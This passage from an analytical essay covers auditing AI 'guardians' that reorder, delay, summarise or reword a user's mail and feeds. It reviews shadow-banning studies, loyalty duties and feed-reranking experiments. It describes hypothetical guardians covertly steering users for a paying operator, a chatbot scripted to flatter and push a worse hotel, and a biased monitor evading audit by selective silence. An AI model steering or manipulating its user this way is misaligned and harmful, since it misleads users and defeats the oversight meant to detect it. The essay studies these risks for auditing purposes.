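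Many earlier comparisons had pooled all the posts from each side. When Ibrahim and Girmay pooled their hourly observations about Israel and Palestine in the same way, they found a difference in views per follower with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. When they instead reduced each account to one number and compared the accounts, the gap practically vanished, with a p-value of 0.81.

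The pooled comparison breaks down because it treats each hourly reading as new evidence. A video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m. The usual correction for this is:

effective sample = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of readings, k is the average number per video, and ρ is the correlation between readings of the same video. The videos on the three topics had 173,050 readings, about 184 each, with a correlation of 0.98, so they are equivalent to roughly 960 independent readings. These came from a few dozen accounts, each of which belonged to one side or the other.

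Ibrahim and Girmay also shuffled the political labels among the accounts, so any difference between the sides was due to chance. The pooled test still found a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account-level test found one 4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The typical pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted mostly in Arabic, and the pro-Israeli videos were much older when the tracking began. With so few accounts, the study could rule out a large gap in reach but not a small one, so it doesn't prove that TikTok treats both sides equally. Even a real gap would have been ambiguous, because low view counts can come from demotion or from an uninterested audience. Ibrahim and Girmay say that only the platform's own logs could distinguish these causes. Outside testing therefore doesn't remove the need for internal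 records on this question.

### Earlier work on Twitter

In 2018 Twitter denied that it shadow banned anyone and blamed some known cases on technical faults. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation on more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020. They checked whether each account was missing from search suggestions or search results, and whether Twitter had hidden its posts in conversations.

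Le Merrer and colleagues found restrictions on 0.50% of the accounts in the networks around French members of parliament and 2.34% of those around randomly chosen users. Restricted accounts also clustered. In the random group, about 17% of a restricted account's contacts were restricted too, compared with 2% for other accounts. The researchers judged it statistically unlikely that a fault striking at random would produce this pattern. A fault triggered by something that connected users had in common might produce it, though, so the result doesn't establish that the restrictions were a policy.

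Their checks could detect accounts or posts that had disappeared, but not those that had moved down. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, came closer to detecting demotion by using view counts, which Twitter began publishing in 2022. After adjusting for each author's popularity, they found that posts linking to other sites typically got about an eighth as much visibility as other posts in a set about the war in Ukraine, and about a quarter as much in a set about the 2024 US election. They couldn't establish from outside that the algorithm caused the difference, and they found no systematic penalty against any political community.

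By then X had restricted researchers' access to its data, so they had to rely on data that others had already collected. A guardian's operator could prevent outside testing just as easily, unless a law or contract prohibited this.

### Steering aimed at one person

Outside tests are good at finding a bias that affects many users but poor at finding one that affects a single user, and a guardian has enough information about its user to produce the second kind. If it has learned that a particular tenant closes the app after hearing from the landlord, it may bury the landlord's emails only for that tenant. A test account has no such history, so the guardian would handle its landlord's emails normally.

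Cen and Shah's method works with hypothetical users, so an auditor could try to copy the tenant with two accounts, one with the tenant's full history and the other with the same history minus the closed app. But much of what the guardian has learned is stored in its own memory, which only the operator can copy.

The server and screen records don't have this weakness, because they cover the tenant's own mail and need no comparison group. If for six weeks the landlord's emails reach the server in the morning and the screen at night, the tenant can see the delay from those records alone. This is the best argument for keeping independent records as well as testing from outside.

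### One more party that sees everything

The usual complaint about independent records is that the person must then trust whoever keeps them. A company that records everything on a person's screen knows more about them than most guardians would, and it might sell that information or have it stolen.

The complaint is weaker at the mail server, because the provider already holds the mail. The screen record would be new, but it could be limited to the guardian's own window and stay on the phone until the user had a reason to share it. For some rules, the phone could do the comparison and send the auditor only the result, although the auditor would then have to trust the program on the phone. A later section covers these protections and their drawbacks.

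Zhao advises that the outside record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and for how long. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* similarly recommends reserving the strongest protection for the records that matter most. Under rule M-1, the phone would keep the text of emails from the landlord, the bank and the energy supplier, but nothing from friends. The phone would therefore have no record of the friend's warning to "get away from that supplier", and the guardian could soften it without breaking the rule.

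## The view that the guardian's powers should be limited instead

Another way to protect the friend's warning about the energy supplier is to forbid the guardian from softening it. Supporters of limits would give a guardian fewer ways to alter messages, so that less depends on someone noticing the changes afterwards.

They argue that a log can come too late to help. The user saw the price comparison only eight minutes before the offer closed. That evening, a perfect log could have explained the delay, but the user would already have lost the £340 saving. A guardian that could hold no message for more than two hours would have shown the offer by 09:05. They also argue that few people would open the log.

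### Choosing a guardian, and what it owes

One check on a guardian is the user's freedom to replace it. Researchers have long proposed letting social media users choose their own "middleware", meaning independent services that rank or moderate posts on somebody else's network. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), tens of thousands of custom feeds are now available, some with tens of thousands of users.

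*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), which studies Bluesky's feeds, questions whether independent providers could match the big platforms' recommendations at their scale. A guardian for one person's mail has much less to process, but it still needs access to that mail. The law review article *consumer agents* (2026) argues that lawmakers may have to remove barriers to such access for services that act on consumers' behalf. It adds that people may trust these services too much or be unable to judge them, so the law may also need to hold some of them to a duty of loyalty. That duty matters here because users who can't see that a guardian is steering them have no reason to switch to another one.

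Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies already owe such a duty to people who rely on their AI assistants for months. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interest, as a trustee does. A trustee who invests the fund in a business she profits from breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgment. By the same reasoning, the energy supplier's fee would put the guardian's operator in breach before the guardian altered any message, so nobody would have to prove steering.

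Lange wants the company to eliminate the conflict if it can, here by giving up the fee. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users. If that fails, the company must stop the activity, which might mean that the guardian leaves energy mail alone. Lange counts audit trails as a neutralising measure, so records are still useful, but only where the conflict remains. Critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce the duty at scale, and feared that it would displace stronger rules.

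*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the law on people who act for others to AI agents. If a shopping agent has secret instructions to favour certain sellers, it is partly working for the company that deployed it, and the user suffers a legal harm by losing some of the benefit. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) would sometimes let a company disclose a conflict of interest instead of removing it.

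Loyalty is a loose standard. Erickson allows that a loyal assistant may sometimes depart from what its user asked for, but warns that it should be an adviser, not a moral authority. A guardian that hid the landlord's email to spare its user stress could be called loyal. Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, suggests a narrower test, under which a loyal agent asked to find a dishwasher would go by the buyer's stated interests. The *Loyal Agents* project, run by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab with Consumer Reports, has since commissioned a framework for testing agents' loyalty, which Greenwood (2026) sets out in *Loyal Agent Evals*.

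*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI companions that learn about a person over time, distinguishes support from manipulation by whether an intervention is transparent, whether the user endorses it, whether it can be reversed, and whose interests it serves. A duty of loyalty addresses the last of these, and specific limits on what a guardian may do to a message can address the other three.

### Keep the original one step away

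Every summary or reworded message could have a button that opens the original, as Gmail's AI Inbox does. The button would be easy to add because the mail server usually keeps the original. It only reverses the rewording for people who press it.

In web search, few people click through to the sources cited in a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These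 differences held after allowing for the type of query, but the study was observational, so it can't prove that the summaries caused them.

Chatbot users check references a little more. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest click rate on references, at about 12%. User satisfaction was high even with a system whose references were less accurate.

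People who need the source behave differently. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 participants searching for research literature opened an average of 3.83 results with AI summaries and 4.67 without. The drop came entirely from topics they already knew. When the researchers set the topic, participants opened slightly more results with summaries. With so few participants, these differences could be chance.

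None of these studies covers private mail, and a tenant has more reason to open a landlord's letter than a searcher has to check a source. But a tenant whose summary reads "You don't need to do anything" has less reason to open the letter, so the button is least likely to help when the summary is most misleading. A stricter limit would require the guardian to show the original in full whenever it contained a deadline or a sum of money. Those messages tend to be long, so the user would save less time.

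### Mark altered text

A visible mark would tell the user that the words on the screen aren't the sender's. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025) tested this in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* with DIY-MOD, a browser extension that softens Reddit posts. Users describe what they want to avoid, and the extension blurs, rewrites or redraws the matching parts. Each altered post gets a "Modified by DIY-MOD" badge, and users can click through to the original.

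Participants in a 15-person trial regarded the badges as essential. One said the badges built trust even when the tool failed, because they showed that the failure was related to the user's own filters. With a badge on the friend's message, the user of the energy inbox would at least have known that "I had a billing problem" might not be what the friend wrote.

A guardian that summarised most of its user's mail would mark most of it as changed, and people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Marking a change also doesn't cancel its effect. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed an AI steering them towards sponsored products, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering.

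### An order the user can work out

A user who can read the rule that sets the order can check the order themselves. Suppose the rule puts messages with a deadline today first, then messages from people in the user's contacts, then everything else, with the oldest first in each group. The energy inbox would then begin with the price comparison, the supplier's letter and the colleague's request for slides. The messages from the friend and the dentist, who are both in the contacts, would come next. If the guardian put the price comparison last, the user could see that it had broken the rule.

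This limit rules out the low scores learned in training that a labelled log can't reveal. But it also gives up the main advantage of learned scores, their ability to pick out an important message without instructions. Simple rules are also easy to exploit, and marketers who knew about this one would start saying that their offers end today.

One compromise is to let users set the priorities for reordering. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an interface in which people choose the values they want their feed to favour, and the software reorders the posts to match. Users still have to trust the software to identify correctly which posts express which values.

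### A maximum delay

A two-hour limit on delays would have prevented most of the harm in the energy case. It would also stop the guardian from holding newsletters until the evening, a feature many people would want, so users should be able to allow longer delays for particular senders. That permission could expire unless renewed. DIY-MOD similarly lets users choose whether a filter lasts 24 hours, one week or indefinitely.

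The limit on delays can't be zero, because the software needs time to work. DIY-MOD took roughly 5 to 15 seconds to process the first 25 posts, longer than the delays that X added to its competitors' links. A limit measured in minutes would permit delays like X's, so preventing them takes a further rule that similar messages from different senders must wait equally long. Messages with deadlines also need a shorter limit than others, since an offer can expire in an hour.

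### No rewording without a request

DIY-MOD alters only posts that match a filter the user has set up. A guardian under the same limit would not have changed the friend's message, and could have shortened the supplier's letter only if the user had asked for summaries.

Users would have to know in advance what they want changed, and their requests tend to be vague. DIY-MOD asks questions to clarify them. When someone uploads a picture of jewellery, for example, it may ask whether they want to avoid all jewellery or certain types. But a guardian can steer the user even when the request is clear. If the user had asked it to soften angry messages, it could have toned down the friend's complaint about the paying supplier and left equally angry complaints about other companies unchanged.

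### AI Watchdog

The strictest limit would let a guardian warn its user but never alter, move or delay anything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested such an assistant, AI Watchdog, in an experiment with 150 people in the United States. It appears as an animated dog beside a chatbot conversation. A separate AI model reads each exchange, and the dog barks when the model detects one of five manipulative tactics, known as dark patterns: flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and harmful advice.

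Participants planned a week in Paris with the chatbot, then researched a presentation on social media. The chatbot had instructions to use each tactic once per task, at fixed points. After each attempt, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One had no protection. Two got a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of those groups also had to write an example. The other two got warnings during the conversation. Participants in one of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while those in the other had to answer them in writing. Everyone could flag a message as manipulative at any time.

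| Group | Followed the steered advice | Average share of manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount compared with no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, while 13% of those who got these warnings did. The researchers had expected warnings that required an answer to work best, but those did no better than the dismissible ones, and the difference between the two was not significant.

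The researchers found no significant effect on flagging, their main preregistered outcome. The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 120 of the 150 participants flagged no manipulative message at all. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. Flattery was especially effective. Participants followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged it 4% of the time.

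These results support limiting the guardian's powers. They show, as the warden experiment did, that a guardian can protect people without any power over their messages. Also, a system that relies on users to notice steering and then check a log would have helped very few of these participants.

The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody paid for the hotel, and groups of 30 are too small to detect modest effects. The detector agreed with the chatbot's script about 80% of the time, down from 92% when the researchers selected it. In the group with dismissible warnings, nearly a third of the warnings came at points where the chatbot's script contained no instruction to manipulate. The compliance figures also cover only steered decisions. If the warnings made people generally wary, they may have rejected good advice as well, and false alarms had a measurable downside in the warden experiment.

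### Who monitors the monitor?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that the warnings changed people's decisions without making them any more aware of manipulation. They worry that a company with other motives could use the same method to steer people, so they want independent audits of the monitor as a basic requirement, alongside audits of the chatbot.

They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device. In their data, people who reported more trust in AI followed more of the steered advice and noticed less manipulation, so a company that collected these conversations could work out which users were easiest to steer.

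A monitor that can only warn is easier to audit than a full guardian, because it can influence people only through its warnings. But it can still choose when to stay silent. If the energy supplier paid the monitor's operator, the monitor could warn about the price comparison's sales tactics and never about the supplier's. Every warning might be fair, and the bias would show only when an auditor compared similar messages from different companies. A second monitor watching the first could be biased too. Seeded messages or independent records avoid this problem, because they let the auditor check what the monitor did without relying on another AI's warnings.

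### Abusive messages

The main objection to these limits is that they remove much of what makes a guardian useful, especially for people who receive abuse. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) found that rewriting hateful comments often shifted their emotional tone from negative towards neutral or positive while keeping the meaning, though a language model, rather than the people targeted, judged the emotions. Someone who gets 50 threats a day may not want each one labelled "softened", with a button that opens the original.

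Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's interviews support some of this. One person worried that visible changes would draw attention to what was behind them, and a later participant said blurred text "makes me want to know more". But another participant disliked a seamless removal because it felt "like something is being hidden". A warning that explained why an image was hidden worked better for one user, who could then move on. Participants also valued being able to open the original when the tool had gone too far.

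People who want softening can ask for it, so the ban on unrequested rewording barely affects them. The rules on marks and originals are harder to apply to them. The guardian could collect the originals in a separate folder, or send them to a friend the user trusts, as some existing tools do when they enlist friends to filter harassment. It should still keep the originals, because a threat can contain a date, a place or evidence for the police. Sending them to a trusted person would also suit Gwern's great-aunt, who is safer if her daughter can open a suspected scam and she can't.

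The reply is more convincing about reordering. A fixed rule would make a guardian noticeably worse at finding the one urgent message among 200, and people who want help with a large volume of messages may reasonably prefer a learned ranking, even if they can't read how it works. They could use the learned ranking for newsletters and posts, and a fixed rule for messages from landlords, banks and doctors.

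Even if the guardian's powers were limited, an auditor would still need records of times and wording to check whether it broke a rule. The advantage of limits is that the auditor can check this without having to work out why the guardian acted.

How much to rely on limits, labels, detailed logs or independent records depends on how strongly soft steering affects people, whether records can be used to detect it, and how much privacy is lost by keeping them. If moving an offer down a list barely affects what people do, labels may be enough, and strict limits would sacrifice useful features for little benefit. If the effect is large, an explanation that arrives after the deadline is a poor remedy. Detailed and independent records are worth keeping only if someone can use them to distinguish steering from ordinary help, but the texts needed for this are also the most private part of the record.

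## How far reordered and filtered feeds move people, and whether they notice

The closest tests of a guardian's influence come from social media. In several experiments since 2024, volunteers installed a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before it appears, and kept using their feeds. The extension changed which posts they saw or where the posts appeared, but not the wording. A guardian would similarly sit between its user and their messages, although mail matters more to most people than a feed does.

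### What the extensions did

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered feeds on X in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier preprint, describes the method in detail.

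Whenever a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted it and sent the posts to the researchers' server. There, a large language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, with one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed. The attitudes included hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that scored 4 or more counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began.

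After three days without changes, the extension started pushing every hostile post far down the feeds of one group. It moved an average of 85 posts per person per day, but 22 or fewer for half the group. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still see the posts, so a verdict log would have listed them all as "allowed". For another group, the extension added an average of 10.9 hostile posts a day, which it took from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

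*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. Three had won a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | What a verdict log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | "Allowed" for everything |
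| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | "Allowed" for everything |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes | "Blocked" for the old posts, nothing about the new ones |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | "Blocked" for the old posts, nothing about the new ones |
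| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | "Allowed" for the old posts, nothing about the new ones |

The two "Uprank" rankings only reordered items, moving the average item by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts instead of moving them. For six weeks, on the same three platforms, the extension hid any post or comment that a scoring program predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The posts below moved up to fill the gap. This is blocking, which a verdict log does record, but the experiment is relevant because shielding people from hostility is a large part of a guardian's job.

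### How many people scroll down

Moving posts down the feed hid almost as many as removing them would have. In the experiment on X, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group, even though the posts were still in the feed. The Warwick extension cut toxic posts from 7.75% of the feed to 0.05%, a reduction of more than 99%. The two experiments targeted different kinds of post, so the comparison is rough. But a verdict log would record "allowed" for the first and "blocked" for the second, although the reader's experience was much the same.

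Unlike a feed, an inbox has an end, so the user of the energy inbox would have reached a message in fifth place without effort. But an inbox that receives 200 items a day is more like a feed, and a guardian could keep a message from its user by putting it in 150th place.

### Feelings towards the other party

The main measure in the X experiment was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates.

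Those figures come from the preprint. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reported the published result as about two degrees in each direction. Stray and colleagues cite it as 2.1 degrees.

Two degrees is not much for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a week of reordering offset about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The average also doesn't show whether everyone warmed by two degrees, or a tenth of the group warmed by 20 and the rest not at all. The researchers found no significant differences between the kinds of participant they had planned to compare, including Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't rule out a small group of very responsive people. A guardian that could identify such people among its users could have a much larger effect on them.

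Over six months, the five rankings in the larger experiment together reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people rating their own party lower, so the 1.5 degrees isn't directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees, which covers only ratings of the other party.

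The fall in polarisation could be a false positive, because it passed only the 5% level and Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes. Ten independent tests at that level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But all five rankings moved the index in the same direction, and the change was similar in size to the one in the X experiment. Individually, only *Add News* (0.044 standard deviations) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) had significant effects. Moving good posts up without moving bad ones down had no significant effect, although the difference between that ranking and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* could also be chance.

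People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

The rankings barely changed how much people used the platforms. Average daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. In the earlier experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. This suggests a guardian could shift its user's opinions without visibly changing how often they opened the app, so an operator or auditor who looked only at usage figures would probably miss the shift.

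### Why the 2020 experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Some people saw the newest posts first, while others saw fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources or less political advertising. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

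The Ranking Challenge team thinks the most likely explanation is that the Meta studies tested different algorithms. In its post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says the Meta studies changed the order of posts or their sources, while its own rankings selected posts by their content. A newest-first feed moves nearly all posts, hostile and friendly alike. Piccardi and colleagues similarly argue that such changes are too diffuse to have a consistent effect.

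A newer experiment supports this. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026) switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, this produced mixed results for political opinions and no change in hostility between the parties. Reordering hostile posts did have an effect on the same platform, so a difference between platforms can't be the whole explanation.

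The results may also be closer together than they look, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is very hard to detect. Suppose researchers compare two groups once, at the end, and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of size d. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

For d = 0.03, this gives about 17,400 people per group. The Ranking Challenge needed fewer because it compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. The Meta studies were also large, but an estimate of zero with a margin of error of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would not rule out an effect this small.

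If the explanation about content is right, the distance a message moves is a poor predictor of how much the move influences the user. A guardian could shuffle a whole inbox with little effect on its user's opinions, but change them by demoting a tenth of the messages because of their content.

### Mood and mental health

Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys among the posts to measure emotions as they happened. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reported 5.05 points less anger on a 100-point scale and 3.68 points less sadness. People whose feeds had more hostile posts reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Neither group's reports of calm or excitement changed.

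In the survey after the experiment, none of the differences in emotion were significant, and the researchers concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. The later survey was also less precise, since it asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion while using social media that week. A brief change in mood could still matter if the user makes a decision while it lasts. Someone who reads three irritating messages just before the landlord's email may send a reply they would not have sent an hour later.

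A guardian that removes hostile messages for its user's sake may make that user feel worse. In the Warwick experiment, people whose feeds had toxic posts removed scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an index of anxiety and depression symptoms. On the standard questionnaires, their anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and their depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12.1 percentage points.

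To check whether hiding posts of any kind would do this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had the extension hide a similar number of posts at random for one of the control groups. This had no significant effect on symptoms. They favour the explanation that toxic posts also carry social information, such as what friends are arguing about and who is on one's own side. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, but this estimate covers only the second of two waves of participants, because the first wave's six-week survey didn't include the question. The harm to mental health was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less.

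This surprising result comes from one experiment with 664 people, fewer than half of the 1,394 who enrolled. Dropout rates were about equal in the treatment and control groups, so dropout is less likely to explain the result. But the Ranking Challenge found no significant change in well-being, even though one of its rankings moved toxic posts down. Earlier experiments cited in the Warwick paper found that people felt better after leaving Facebook altogether. Someone should repeat the Warwick experiment before anyone bases a guardian's design on it.

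If the result holds, it is a problem for guardians, because so much of an inbox comes from people the user knows. When the guardian in the energy example softened the friend's message, it also hid that the friend was angry and still £200 out of pocket. A user who had asked for gentler messages might find this helpful and still end up lonelier. This is a guess, because the experiment tested hiding rather than softening.

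### What participants noticed

After the X experiment, the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of the site, and 74.2% reported no impact. The others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

The 74.2% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes the control groups, who had no reordering to notice. The Warwick team ran a fairer test by asking people with filtered and unfiltered feeds whether their social media experience had changed during the study. The filtered group had lost nearly all the toxic posts from their feeds, and their symptoms had got worse on average, but they reported slightly less change than the others. The average answers differed by only 0.03 on a five-point scale, with a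 standard error of 0.10, so the true difference is probably no more than about a quarter of a point either way.

A general question could still miss a few people who had worked out what was going on. The extension also left one visible trace on Facebook, where the words "Deleted comment" replaced each hidden comment.

Stray and colleagues describe their participants as "blinded", meaning they did not know which ranking they had. But scores on an index of experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The index combines questions about meaningful connections, useful things learned, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. Most of the fall came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both put unfamiliar political posts into the feed. People can apparently find a feed slightly worse without knowing somebody has changed it, and a guardian's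 user might similarly blame the senders for a duller or more annoying inbox.

These volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a guardian would, since they had installed software from a research project, but less reason to care, since missing a post about politics did them no harm. The sender of a private message may also ask about it, which gives the user a clue that feeds usually don't. If a friend says on the phone, "Didn't you get my message about the supplier?", the user learns that something went wrong, but a company whose offer arrived too late will rarely ask.

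The AI Watchdog experiment described earlier suggests that caring about the outcome may not help people much in noticing manipulation, since the typical participant flagged none of a chatbot's manipulative messages while choosing a hotel. Those messages were on the screen, whereas a user who wants to detect reordering has to notice what is missing from it.

### Delay, summaries and softened wording

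None of these three experiments measured the effect of delay. The researchers treated it as a nuisance and kept it the same for everyone. On X, the first load of the feed took about three seconds longer in every group. Stray and colleagues gradually increased the delay to 1.2 seconds over each participant's first two weeks, so that a sudden wait would not drive people to uninstall the extension. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with a similar extension, hiding posts more slowly did not affect people's experience.

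All of these delays last seconds, so we can infer little from them about an email that a guardian holds for ten hours. If the user misses a deadline as a result, the effect is clear without an experiment. It is harder to establish when the user still has time to act but less time to think, compare prices or ask a friend.

The feed results also don't show how far rewording moves people. Anyone who reaches a post that software has moved can still judge it by the author's own words, whereas a summary or softened message changes those words and may give no sign that there was more to know. Chapekis and colleagues found that people seldom click through to the sources behind a search summary, but their data don't show what those people came to believe. SoftBank measured anger in its processed audio, which doesn't establish whether call-centre staff treated softened complaints as less serious. To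 learn how far a softened message moves someone, researchers would have to give some people the original and others the altered version, then compare what they do.

### From a feed to one person's guardian

In a long list, most people never reach what the software has moved down, and they don't notice that it has moved. Both findings probably apply to a crowded inbox too, because they depend on ordinary reading habits.

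The size of the effect is much less certain. It could be larger with a guardian that controls every channel, because the experiments changed only part of what people saw. The Ranking Challenge's extension worked on desktop computers, but most social media use is on phones, where participants still had their normal feeds. Its researchers expect that this made the effect look smaller.

A guardian could also adjust to how its user responds, for example if it had a record of a tenant closing the app after hearing from the landlord. Two of the five rankings used some personal information, such as the topics in someone's feed or their answers to a political survey, but neither adjusted to that person's responses. The experiments therefore don't show how much such adjustment would add to a ranking's effect.

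How far a feed moves people also depends on what would have to change. Feelings about a political party build up over decades, so one week's posts add little, but a decision about an energy tariff may depend on a single message. In the AI Watchdog experiment, for example, people's choice of hotel depended heavily on whether they got warnings. The steering there came from a chatbot's recommendations, not the order of messages, but the result suggests that everyday decisions can shift much more than political feelings do.

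There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. People read personal mail more carefully than a feed, and important senders tend to try again by phone or letter. The X experiment ran during an election campaign and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, so its participants were likely to be influenced. Changing the order of messages may have less influence on someone deciding whether to answer a dentist.

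These experiments don't support the idea that small effects add up over years. Six months of altered feeds produced about the same size of change as one week did, but the rankings and measures were different, so this is only weak evidence against a steady build-up. The feedback loop in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, where everyone's altered messages influence everyone else, also remains untested. Each of these extensions changed the feeds of scattered volunteers, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for all its users at once.

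Two degrees on a thermometer is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how far a guardian could move people. It may be about right for slow-moving opinions, but it is probably the wrong kind of measure for decisions with a deadline.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give people a working guardian for their mail and messages for about four months. Participants would agree beforehand that it might alter some items and that they would learn the details afterwards. To avoid harming anyone, the guardian would alter only messages sent by the researchers, such as real £20 offers with a deadline, and nothing from landlords, doctors or friends.

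For each offer, the software would randomly either show it unchanged or alter it in one of four ways: holding it until an hour before the deadline, placing it near the bottom, leaving the deadline out of a summary, or softening its wording. The main outcome would be whether the person took the money. This would measure what people do instead of how warmly they feel, and would allow the effects of delay, order, summaries and tone to be compared using the same measure.

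The numbers are manageable. If 15% of people accept an offer in its original form and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, they need about this many people for each version:

n = 7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Sending each person several offers would reduce the number of people, though not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

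To test what personal knowledge adds, the experiment would have half of the guardians spend the first month learning how their users respond to messages. Those guardians would then choose the alteration they expected to work best on each user, while the other half continued to choose at random. If users in the two groups accepted offers at similar rates, there would be much less reason to worry about a guardian that knows its user. If the informed guardians reduced acceptance much more than the others, the feed experiments would have seriously understated the risk.

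Testing whether people notice changes requires a separate group whose guardian alters nothing. At the end, all participants would guess whether their guardian had altered any messages. With 1,000 people split equally between the two groups, a success rate between about 47% and 53% would be consistent with chance. Participants would then try to pick the altered message from each of several pairs, to test whether they can spot a change once they know to look for it.

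Even this experiment would leave out the messages that matter most, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers hide a real rent rise from a tenant. Evidence about such cases will have to come from guardians people already use and whatever records those guardians keep.

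## Whether a log can tell steering from ordinary help

A guardian that shortens or rewords messages will change what some of them mean, even if its operator wants it to be faithful. A changed meaning in the log therefore doesn't prove steering. To recognise steering, an auditor first needs to know how much well-meant edits usually change the meaning of messages, and in which direction.

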